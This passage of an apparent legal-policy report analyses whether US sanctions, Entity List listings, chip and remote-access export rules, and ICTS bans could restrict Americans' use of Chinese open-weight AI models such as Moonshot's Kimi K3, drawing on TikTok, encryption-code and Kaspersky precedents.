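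Moonshot has kept more control over its model. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* (2024) suggests that the court's reasoning would not protect an organisation with some control over its network, and Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who make their smart contracts upgradeable may bring them back within OFAC's reach. Both articles are about cryptocurrency, whereas Moonshot's control is legal rather than technical and applies only to certain companies. For those companies, though, the Treasury could plausibly argue that Moonshot never gave up control of the model.

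### The informational-materials exemption

Even if the Treasury won the argument about property, it would still face IEEPA's exemption for information. IEEPA does not let the president "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of information or informational materials, commercial or not. Congress added the exemption in 1988, after the government had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries. It is often called the Berman Amendment, after its sponsor, Representative Howard Berman.

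OFAC read the first version of the exemption for informational materials narrowly, and Congress broadened it in 1994. The current text, which the Justice Department repeats in eCFR's *§ 202.502 Information or informational materials*, protects information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". OFAC's list of examples, reproduced by FindLaw, is expressly incomplete. It includes publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds, but not software or model weights.

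The exemption does not cover certain export-controlled goods. *31 C.F.R. § 587.304 Information or informational materials*, as copied by Chanrobles, applies this exclusion to exports from the United States, so it would not help the government stop Americans from importing K3. It might affect an American company that modified K3 and exported the result.

Every order under IEEPA is subject to the exemption. The president could write a new order on distillation that doesn't require proof of trade secret theft, but the exemption would still apply. It would also apply to an emergency declaration restricting commercial dealings in Chinese models, one of the measures officials floated in the summer, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Congress could remove the obstacle by amending IEEPA or passing a separate law.

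**The TikTok rulings.** Courts have already relied on the exemption to block a ban on a Chinese app. In August 2020 President Trump issued an order under IEEPA against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Commerce Department then banned app stores from offering TikTok and American companies from hosting its data. On 27 September Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban hours before it was to take effect, and in December he blocked the rest. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia also blocked the ban in October, in a separate case brought by three TikTok creators.

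The government argued that it was regulating business dealings between companies and had not forbidden anyone to post videos. Both judges found that TikTok's videos were informational materials and that cutting off the app would indirectly restrict their import and export, which IEEPA also forbids. President Biden withdrew the order in 2021 before any appeals court had ruled on this point. Congress later passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or leave the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The exemption did not apply to that law because it limits only the president's powers under IEEPA.

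If K3's weights are informational materials, the TikTok rulings would make it hard for OFAC to order Hugging Face to take down every copy and then claim it had only regulated a hosting business. But the judges were protecting videos people exchanged through TikTok, and did not hold that TikTok's software was itself informational material. A model running on an American's computer carries no messages between people, so the weights themselves would have to qualify as informational materials.

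OFAC accepts that the exemption covers finished works, but its regulations generally exclude works "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, along with changes or improvements to a work and services such as marketing. OFAC applied these limits strictly in 2003, when it told an American engineering society that editing articles by authors in Iran could require a licence. Publishers sued, and in 2004 OFAC issued a general licence for most normal publishing work without abandoning its view of what the exemption covers.

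The limits have some support in the courts. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer in Pennsylvania, sold companies in Iran a program that helped them plan chemical production, and argued that the program was information. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2011. It accepted OFAC's rule on unfinished works as a reasonable reading of the statute and noted that he adapted the program to his customers' needs. But the court deferred to OFAC in a way that *Loper Bright* no longer allows.

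### Harrell's argument and the best reply

Peter Harrell, a specialist in trade and technology controls who served in the Biden administration, doubts that the government could stop Americans from downloading open weights. According to the newsletter Interconnected, he thinks it is unclear whether courts would allow such a ban, because a download might be an exempt transfer of information rather than a service or other transaction that the government can control. Harrell does not object to such controls in general. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he called the wish to restrict Chinese software and connected devices understandable, but warned that the rules could spread to ordinary trade because even household goods such as toasters now connect to the internet.

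His argument is persuasive for a file like K3's. Moonshot finished the weights before publishing them, so they meet OFAC's requirement that the work already exist. Moonshot performs no service for the person who downloads them. The statute protects "any" information in whatever format, and a large language model holds a lot of information in compressed form, so someone with no internet connection can ask it about contract law or the history of Peru. An encyclopedia on CD-ROM, which Congress plainly meant to protect, also combined text with software for searching it.

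The best reply is that weights are functional data. People don't read them and would learn nothing by opening the file. The Justice Department took this approach in its 2025 rules on sending Americans' personal data to China and other countries, which also rest on IEEPA. In those rules, eCFR's *§ 202.226 Information or informational materials* limits the exemption to "expressive material". The department meant to leave out technical and functional data, and OFAC could adopt the same definition. Otherwise the exemption would cover almost any digital file, including imported hacking tools, which are also finished code. Congress is very unlikely to have intended that in 1988.

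The reply is weak because the word "expressive" does not appear in the statute. The Justice Department added it, and after *Loper Bright* a court would not have to accept it. A judge might also distinguish a program that does a job, such as damaging a computer, from a model that mainly produces text. American companies are already making related arguments about American models. In June 2026 Legion Legaltech sued over a Commerce Department order that restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the company's complaint describes the model as informational material. A ruling for Legion Legaltech on that point would also help users of Chinese models.

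Harrell's doubt therefore seems justified for simply downloading a model. It is much weaker when someone sends questions to a model hosted in Beijing, because the answers do not exist until the customer asks. OFAC also already treats cloud computing as a service it can prohibit, as it has in its sanctions on Russia.

### Whether weights are speech

Americans who lost on the exemption could still rely on the First Amendment, which limits Congress as well as the president. Moonshot itself would have little to gain from it, because foreigners abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution. But its American users have a right to receive material from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign "communist political propaganda," including the *Peking Review*, until the addressee asked for it in writing.

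The cases on computer code come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and publishing it online could count as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. In 1999 three judges of the Ninth Circuit held that Snuffle's source code, the version programmers write and read, was expressive enough for First Amendment protection, and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never ruled. According to Lawfare, the government eventually let Bernstein publish, and other courts have often cited the opinion even though it has no legal force.

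Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected, since programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. That opinion still stands. But the court added that the government may regulate what code does under a more lenient test, which weighs the public interest against the burden on speech. In 2001 another appeals court applied that test to a program for copying DVDs and upheld an order barring a magazine from posting it.

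These decisions only partly apply to weights. Bernstein could explain an idea to another mathematician by showing him Snuffle, but Moonshot's engineers could not explain anything by showing someone a list of 2.8 trillion numbers. Weights are closer to object code, the compiled version of a program that a computer runs and people can't readily follow. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the First Amendment criticism of a Californian AI safety bill "quite weak". That criticism included the theory that weights, like code, are speech.

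Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech because of how developers make them and what they make them from. On that view, a court would demand a compelling reason for any ban. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and advises any government that licenses weights to include speech protections either way.

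Even with constitutional protection, the users might still lose. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but upheld the law because it found the government's concern about Chinese access to Americans' data sufficient. The government would have a comparable argument if it restricted K3 for its capabilities, such as in cyberattacks, but a weaker one if it banned K3 for the political slant of its answers. A ban intended to punish distillation would be unrelated to K3's message, which would help the government, but officials would have to explain why they needed to burden American users when they could penalise Moonshot directly.

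### Why the licence matters

Moonshot released its earlier model, K2, in July 2025 under a slightly altered MIT licence. A company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2", but it did not have to pay or contact Moonshot.

K3's licence requires much more. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the new clause, which applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service business" or has an affiliate that does. If the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the software, or anything derived from it, "for any commercial purpose".

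The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3, so it catches nearly every established cloud company. The clause also covers more than the resale of K3. Interconnected expects that most companies can use the model internally without paying, and a bank or a carmaker probably can. But Amazon sells access to models, so on a literal reading it would need Moonshot's agreement even to let its own programmers use K3.

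Moonshot has good commercial reasons for the clause. It had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted K3 and paused new subscriptions after the launch. Few customers can run the 1.56-terabyte model themselves, because it needs expensive hardware. Companies that can run it for others are therefore a likely source of income. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* says that in August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for as much as 30 per cent of their revenue from K3, but that the talks were at an early stage and had produced no agreement. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants* says Moonshot had reportedly signed similar deals with smaller cloud platforms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sees a wider pattern, and says in its November report on Chinese open-weight models that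 "the monetization phase has begun".

A revenue share would give the Treasury the property interest it might otherwise struggle to find. Suppose an American hosting company sells 100 billion tokens of K3's output a month at $15 per million, the price most providers charged at launch. It would take in $1.5 million and, at a 30 per cent share, owe Moonshot $450,000. If OFAC listed Moonshot, both the debt and the contract would be blocked property. Interconnected makes the same point, and adds that a contract would also make the Commerce Department's ICTS rules easier to apply. Those rules can ban transactions with foreign adversaries' technology companies.

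The hosting company could not solve the problem by ending the contract and continuing to sell K3. It would then be breaking the licence, and Moonshot could accuse it of copyright infringement. The Treasury could also say that the company was still dealing in Moonshot's property. The more Moonshot insists on its rights in the weights, the easier it is for OFAC to show that Moonshot has an interest in them.

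The company's one respectable defence would be that the exemption covers commercial trade in information, which can include payment for a finished work. In *Kalantari v. NITV* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that an American could lawfully buy exclusive rights to Iranian films despite the embargo on Iran. If K3's weights are informational material, as films are, a simple fee for the right to use them might be exempt too. But the company would first have to win Harrell's argument, and few companies would risk OFAC's penalties to test the defence. It would also be weaker if the contract obliged Moonshot to provide technical support or future versions, since OFAC does not exempt services or unfinished works.

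### Five uses of a Chinese model, from safest to riskiest

If OFAC put Moonshot on the SDN List under the cyber order and issued no licence allowing business with it, an American's legal risk would depend on how much they dealt with the company.

Downloading the weights would carry the least risk, especially from a copy hosted by someone other than Moonshot. The file is already complete and free to download, and OFAC told Americans in 2022 that they could copy and share the Tornado Cash code. Downloading from Moonshot's own website would be riskier because Moonshot would be supplying the file directly. Hugging Face, an American company, might have to close Moonshot's account, as GitHub did with Tornado Cash's developers.

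Private use would be almost as safe for most people. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 to analyse its July break-in, but it ran the model on its own hardware and paid Z.ai nothing. If Z.ai had been under sanctions, the Treasury would have had to argue that Z.ai kept an interest in Hugging Face's copy, which is the weakest part of its case. A company that installed K3 itself on servers rented from an American cloud provider would be in a similar position, unless K3's separate-agreement clause covered it, because it would then need a contract with Moonshot.

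Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, raises harder questions. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative later hosted in Europe. Sanctions law has no percentage test for how much of an altered model is still Moonshot's, since the 50 percent rule measures only the ownership of companies. K3's licence extends to derivative works, so any interest Moonshot has in the original probably continues in the altered version. OFAC's exclusion for changes to a work could also create legal risk, though OFAC has mainly applied it to Americans who help a sanctioned author. An American who fine-tuned K3 alone and used the result privately would still have a good defence. One who sold it as a product would attract more attention, and one who asked Moonshot's engineers for help would be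 receiving a service from a blocked company.

Selling access to K3 under a contract with Moonshot would almost certainly be unlawful, because the seller would owe money to a blocked company and would be using its model on agreed terms. *Van Loon* would not help, since this contract has two parties and either can enforce its rights. The seller's only real hope would be the argument from *Kalantari*. A hosting company below the $20 million threshold needs no contract, so its position would be closer to that of a private user. However, it would still be selling a Moonshot product that OFAC was trying to keep out of the market.

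Using Moonshot's own service would be the riskiest way to use its model. A developer in Ohio who connects an app to Moonshot's computers sends requests, receives newly written answers and usually pays for them. Receiving these services from a sanctioned company would be illegal even if Moonshot charged nothing. But the Treasury might have no power to stop the developer from running the same weights on a computer in Ohio, even though the answers would be much the same.

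## What would the Entity List and other export controls do?

If the Commerce Department put a Chinese developer on the Entity List, nobody could send it American chips, software or unpublished technical information without a licence. Americans could still download its models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and in July 2026 the American company Hugging Face ran one of Z.ai's models without needing permission. Controls on computing power are a bigger threat to Chinese developers. In November 2026 the department tightened them for every company headquartered in China, including those that nobody has accused of distillation.

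### How a company gets onto the list

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Entity List, so the president doesn't have to declare an emergency under IEEPA to use it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), to list a company, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The test does not require a theft or any other crime.

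The Entity List test is easier to meet than the tests for Treasury sanctions. The cyber order requires misappropriation or unauthorised access, and PAIPA requires the theft of a trade secret. According to Just Security, the record on DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax appears to satisfy the Entity List test. That seems legally right, because thousands of false accounts traced to named companies are specific facts, and the White House has said why it considers such campaigns harmful.

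The interagency committee that controls the list can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). If Moonshot agreed to close its networks of accounts in return for removal, any department on the committee could block the removal. Bessent could not make that deal on his own, although the president could overrule the committee.

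BIS can list a company without warning or public comment. The company can ask to be removed, which BIS estimates takes 15 hours of paperwork. The company can also sue, but it is unlikely to win because the 2018 Act exempts these decisions from the general law on challenging government agencies. Xiaomi had used that law against the Defense Department. Esquel, a Hong Kong shirt maker, sued after BIS listed one of its subsidiaries over forced labour in Xinjiang, and in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing.

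### What a listing would forbid

The Entity List creates a licence requirement for exports, re-exports and transfers within a country "when a listed entity is a party to the transaction", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The regulations define a party for this purpose as a buyer, an intermediary who receives the goods, the final recipient or the user, but not the seller. If BIS listed Moonshot, an American would not need a licence to download Kimi K3, because they would be receiving a file from Moonshot and sending it nothing. Axios' report in July that listing Chinese laboratories would "effectively cut off U.S. access" was therefore wrong about downloads.

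The report was closer to the truth about Moonshot's own online service, because customers send data to it. The regulations cover unpublished software and technical information, even ordinary kinds. A programmer in the US who pasted her employer's private source code into Moonshot's chatbot to find a mistake would probably be exporting software to a listed company. Asking for a recipe would not send anything the regulations cover. Many people use these models mainly for programming, so a cautious employer would probably forbid the service altogether. The programmer could safely give the same code to a copy of K3 running on her employer's computers.

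| Dealing with a listed developer | Would the listing require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Downloading its published weights | No |
| Paying it for a subscription or a share of sales | No |
| Giving its chatbot private source code | Probably |
| Emailing it an unpublished bug fix | Yes |
| Publishing the same fix for everyone | No |
| Selling it American chips or servers | Yes |
| Renting it computing power | Not on BIS's long-standing view, though the November 2026 rule may require one |

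The rules differ for bug fixes because the regulations generally do not cover published software. An American engineer who fixed a bug in the code that runs K3 could post the fix on a public website, and Moonshot could copy it. Similarly, after BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, Google had to stop supplying its own apps for new Huawei phones, but Huawei could keep using the published part of Google's Android system.

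The table also shows that a listing is much milder than blocking sanctions. If Moonshot were listed, an American hosting company that owed it a share of K3 sales could keep paying, but could not send Moonshot's engineers any unpublished code for making K3 run faster. Such partners might well want to exchange that kind of code.

BIS can choose how widely a listing applies and how strictly officials judge licence applications. A listing often covers everything subject to the export regulations and carries a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. The regulations apply to goods in the United States, American goods anywhere in the world, and some foreign goods made with American technology or parts. Under such a listing, a dealer in Malaysia would need a licence to sell Moonshot a server with Nvidia chips, just as a dealer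 in Texas would.

BIS has traditionally not treated renting out computing power as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it said that a customer who uses software remotely, without receiving a copy, has not imported it. Just Security considers this one of the Entity List's main weaknesses. Chinese developers have rented computing power from American cloud companies through intermediaries, and have physically carried training data to data centres in South-East Asia. The new sanctions order that Just Security recommends would close this gap. Just Security would also exempt discussions of AI safety from any listing, so that American researchers could still share their methods with Chinese laboratories.

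### Z.ai since its listing

Z.ai is the best test of how a listing affects a developer of open-weight models. BIS listed the company, then known as Zhipu AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces through AI. The company said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

The listing cut Z.ai off from American hardware, private software and technical help unless the supplier obtained a licence. But the most advanced chips already needed a licence for any buyer in China under rules from 2022, so the listing may have had little effect at first. It became more of a handicap in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and similar products with a case-by-case review. A listing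 overrides that change, as Just Security points out, so an American supplier had a much better chance of getting permission to sell H200s to Moonshot than to Z.ai.

Z.ai nevertheless kept releasing models. It published the weights of GLM-4.5 under the permissive MIT licence in July 2025, and sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its GLM 5.2 was the model that Hugging Face used in July 2026. On 23 November 2026 it released the 750-billion-weight GLM-5.4. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that a new design lets this model match others three or four times its size. A larger model, GLM-5.5, is late, but the newspaper's sources blamed American developers' defences against distillation and the new limits on computing power, not the listing.

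The listing did not stop Z.ai from building competitive models or Americans from using them. It may still have slowed the company down, but nobody knows what Z.ai would have released by now with easier access to American chips. Z.ai may have avoided some of the damage by renting computing power abroad.

### The withheld listing of DeepSeek

The interagency committee has already approved listings for DeepSeek and more than a hundred other companies, but the administration has withheld them for diplomatic reasons. Stan, citing Reuters, says the vote took place in 2025 and also covered the memory-chip maker CXMT. An approval normally leads to a listing, but BIS had not published one for DeepSeek by early December.

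The committee voted before OpenAI and Anthropic published their detailed accusations of distillation in February 2026, so it probably relied mainly on other grounds, such as DeepSeek's alleged support for China's military and intelligence operations. BIS therefore has no obvious precedent for listing a developer because of distillation, though the test is worded broadly enough to allow it.

### The suspended rule on affiliates

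The Entity List currently has no equivalent of OFAC's 50 percent rule, so a listed company can set up a subsidiary that is not on the list. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, has documented listed Chinese technology companies doing this within weeks, according to Just Security.

BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). The rule took effect at once but was suspended after six weeks. The White House announced the suspension on 1 November, after trade talks with China, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) set it to last until 9 November 2026.

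When that date came, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed the rule again. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027 and gives no reason, though DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce between the two countries. The rule will apply again after that date unless BIS extends the suspension again.

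Until then, if BIS listed Moonshot, a new Moonshot subsidiary could buy ordinary American software or office servers without a licence, as long as it was not simply a front for its parent. It would still need a licence for advanced AI chips, which matter more to an AI developer, because the suspension does not change the chip rules for companies with a Chinese parent.

### Why published weights fall outside export controls

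Export controls would do little to stop Americans from downloading K3, because a download from abroad is an import. They could affect an American company that improved K3 and sent the new weights abroad. The company would need a licence to send them privately to a company on the Entity List, but if it published them, the exclusion for published material would normally apply.

The only export rule written specifically for weights also excluded published ones. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 as part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered closed weights (those a developer keeps private) if training them took more than 10²⁶ calculations. That was roughly twice the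 amount used for the most advanced models of the time. Exporting such weights anywhere would have required a licence, except for companies from the United States and 18 friendly countries if they stored the weights securely.

The rule also covered open-weight models that a company had improved in private, but only if the private training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations and a quarter of the total. Suppose a company took an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ calculations and added 4 × 10²⁵ of its own. The total would be 1.3 × 10²⁶, which is above the main threshold, and a quarter of that is 3.25 × 10²⁵. The company's share would exceed both limits, so it would need a licence to export the weights. It would not need one if it had added only 2 × 10²⁵.

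Closed models were also exempt if they took less training than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. This was sensible, since a ban on exporting Claude's weights would hardly stop a foreign buyer who could download an equally good model for free. Every advance in open-weight models could therefore have reduced the number of closed models the rule controlled. If Moonshot had published a model as good as Anthropic's best, the American government would have lost much of its control over exports of Anthropic's weights.

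The rule could reach models made outside the United States. If a Chinese developer had trained a sufficiently large closed model on chips under American export controls, the model's weights would have been subject to American rules too. The developer could have avoided this by publishing the weights.

BIS never enforced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would abandon the rule, and BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal removed the export category for model weights. Private weights may still fall under the broader headings for software and technology, and a listed company would need a licence to receive them.

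### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Five months before that repeal, the Commerce Department had tried to control two models without using the category for weights. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos.

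Mayer Brown considers two parts of the order new. The department treated a whole model, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled item, and it treated using a model over the internet as an export. The second position is hard to reconcile with the three advisory opinions on remote access, which are still on BIS's website. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Lawmakers would have little need to pass it if BIS already had that power.

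If the courts accepted the order's reasoning, the government could use export controls directly against distillation. It could require a licence before any Chinese company used Claude, and each answer MiniMax obtained through a false account would then be an unlicensed export. The resellers who supplied the accounts could be liable for helping. Anthropic might be liable as well, because civil penalties for export violations generally do not depend on fault. American developers might not welcome a rule that made them responsible for customers who hid their identities.

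The same reasoning would not help the government remove K3 from American computers. Anthropic could switch off Fable because it ran the model itself, but Moonshot cannot switch off other people's copies of K3. The order also restricted what foreigners could get from an American company, while a ban on K3 would restrict what Americans could get from a foreign one.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, has challenged the order in court, arguing among other things that the department exceeded its powers. It describes Fable as informational material, and the 2018 Act does not let BIS control exports that IEEPA's exemption for such material protects. If a court accepted that description, its ruling could limit both export controls and sanctions on models.

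### Chips for Chinese companies outside China

Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a model, and the government can control chips far more easily than files. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company is in another country. In January 2025 BIS moved most of that requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule. When the agency stopped enforcing that rule four months later, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

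Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese AI companies might have obtained chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell series through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, without the required licences. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that the licence requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* adds that an exporter can be liable for violating the requirement even if it didn't know that the buyer had a Chinese parent.

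BIS allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice". The guidance also did not stop a Thai company with no Chinese owner from buying Nvidia chips and renting them to Moonshot, because the buyer would not be Chinese.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, covers that kind of arrangement. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts. Officials will consider each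 application for other uses on its merits.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. According to Perkins Coie's figures for the old diffusion rule, 50,000 high-end chips have about 790 million units, so the new threshold equals roughly 760 of those chips. That is still enough to train a capable model slowly. DeepSeek said that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on similar chips, or about five months on 760 of them. K3 has about four times as many weights as V3 and would presumably take much longer.

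A developer might try to stay below the threshold by renting a few hundred chips in each of several data centres. The rule therefore counts sites together if they are linked to work as a single system. Separate sites could still be useful for answering customers' questions, because each can run its own copy of a model, but they are much less useful for training, which requires the chips to exchange results constantly.

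The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers. If a Thai operator bought chips for local banks and later rented them to Moonshot, it could then need a licence, even though the chips never moved. Operators that sold significant computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January.

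The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions. The White House has accused Moonshot of using restricted chips in Thailand, so this requirement could affect the company even if no data centre operator there admits to serving it.

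The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the writing to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The Treasury had thus helped to restrict all the Chinese developers accused of distillation before it had sanctioned any of them. The restriction does not depend on the developers' conduct, so if one stopped distilling American models, its suppliers would still need the same licences.

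### Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary

Four days after the rule took effect, BIS filed the listing of seven companies in South-East Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation over its Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Bot Mutiny reports that American investigators, working with Singapore's police, inspected the company in June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, but no charges have been reported.

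BIS acted on the risk of diversion, so it did not need to wait for charges. It did not say that any of the seven companies had diverted chips. It also listed Megaspeed's Singaporean and Thai companies separately, which was safer while the Affiliates Rule was suspended.

Two of the seven companies have reported links to Alibaba. Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to a *New York Times* report cited by The Business Times. The November rule would now require a licence for such an arrangement if it involved enough computing power. The other company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. According to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026), Alibaba called the subsidiary's listing "erroneous", denied diverting any restricted chips and promised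 to "seek all legal avenues" to defend its rights. The listing of Apex does not extend to Alibaba itself, and Americans can still download Alibaba's Qwen models.

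## Which other rules could keep Chinese models out of American products?

The Commerce Department can forbid Americans to import or use foreign technology that it considers a security risk under its information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules. It used them in 2024 to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software. The rules suit a ban on Chinese models better than sanctions, which target a developer and its property, or export controls, which cover what leaves the country. But they rest on IEEPA and probably share its exemption for information. So far, the government has limited its bans on Chinese models almost entirely to its own computers.

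### From the 2019 order to a ban

In May 2019 President Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency under IEEPA over technology from foreign adversaries. It lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit the "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of a product or service on two conditions. Its designer, maker or supplier must be owned, controlled or directed by a foreign adversary, or subject to its jurisdiction. The transaction must also pose an undue risk of sabotage to American technology or of catastrophe for critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

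The final rules, published in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), name China as a foreign adversary and treat any company headquartered there as subject to Chinese jurisdiction. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are all headquartered in China, so any dispute would be about the risk.

A review starts when another department refers a case or Commerce opens one itself. If officials think a transaction poses one of the listed risks, they give other departments 21 days to comment. After giving those departments another 21 days' notice, the Secretary can issue an Initial Determination, which proposes a ban or conditions. The company has 30 days to reply, or 60 with an extension, and can offer changes that would reduce the risk. After more consultation, the Secretary allows the transaction, with or without conditions, or prohibits it. The minimum waiting periods add up to 72 days, not including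 the investigation.

Commerce can review a whole class of transactions at once, such as everything that one company supplies. It can also write a rule for a type of product, as it did for cars in January 2025. That rule bars Chinese and Russian software from the systems that drive new passenger cars or connect them to outside networks, starting with the 2027 model year. It exempts open-source software whose human-readable source code is fully available. If Commerce wrote a similar rule for AI, it would have to decide whether to also exempt published weights, which nobody can read.

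### Kaspersky

Kaspersky is a Russian company whose antivirus software ran on computers across the United States. According to Sidley's *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination Banning Certain Software Products and Services*, the Department of Homeland Security banned it from federal networks in 2017. In August 2021 the Justice Department asked Commerce to review Kaspersky's sales to everyone else in the country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), Commerce subpoenaed the company in May 2022, sent it a proposed ban in October 2023 and received its formal reply in January 2024. Commerce announced the ban on 20 June 2024, almost three years after the referral, which is long enough for an AI model to go from leading the rankings to being obsolete.

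In its published decision, Commerce cited what Kaspersky could do and did not accuse it of any particular attack. Russian law requires the company to help the country's security service. Its software had access to everything on a customer's computer and sent some data to the company's servers. Kaspersky could also have put malicious code in an update or withheld an update that a customer needed. The company offered to change its American staffing and operations, but Commerce rejected the offer because engineers in Russia would still have had access.

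Commerce barred Kaspersky from making new agreements with Americans from 20 July 2024. From 29 September, it also barred the company from sending them updates, and barred anyone in the United States from reselling its software or building it into another product. Existing customers could keep using the software without legal penalty, but at their own risk, according to Lewis Brisbois' *BIS Issues First Ever Final Determination Against U.S. Company*. Commerce had little need to pursue them, because antivirus software soon stops being useful without updates. A downloaded model works just as well a year later, so the same approach would give existing users of Kimi K3 much less reason to stop using it.

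The Treasury acted a day after Commerce's announcement. Nixon Peabody's *Final Determination Prohibiting Russian Kaspersky Software* (2024) says that OFAC sanctioned twelve of Kaspersky's executives and senior managers. OFAC did not sanction the company or its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky. He was the majority owner, so listing him would have blocked the whole company under the 50 percent rule. The government could treat a Chinese developer the same way, with Commerce restricting the product and the Treasury sanctioning individuals.

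### Whether the rules cover weights

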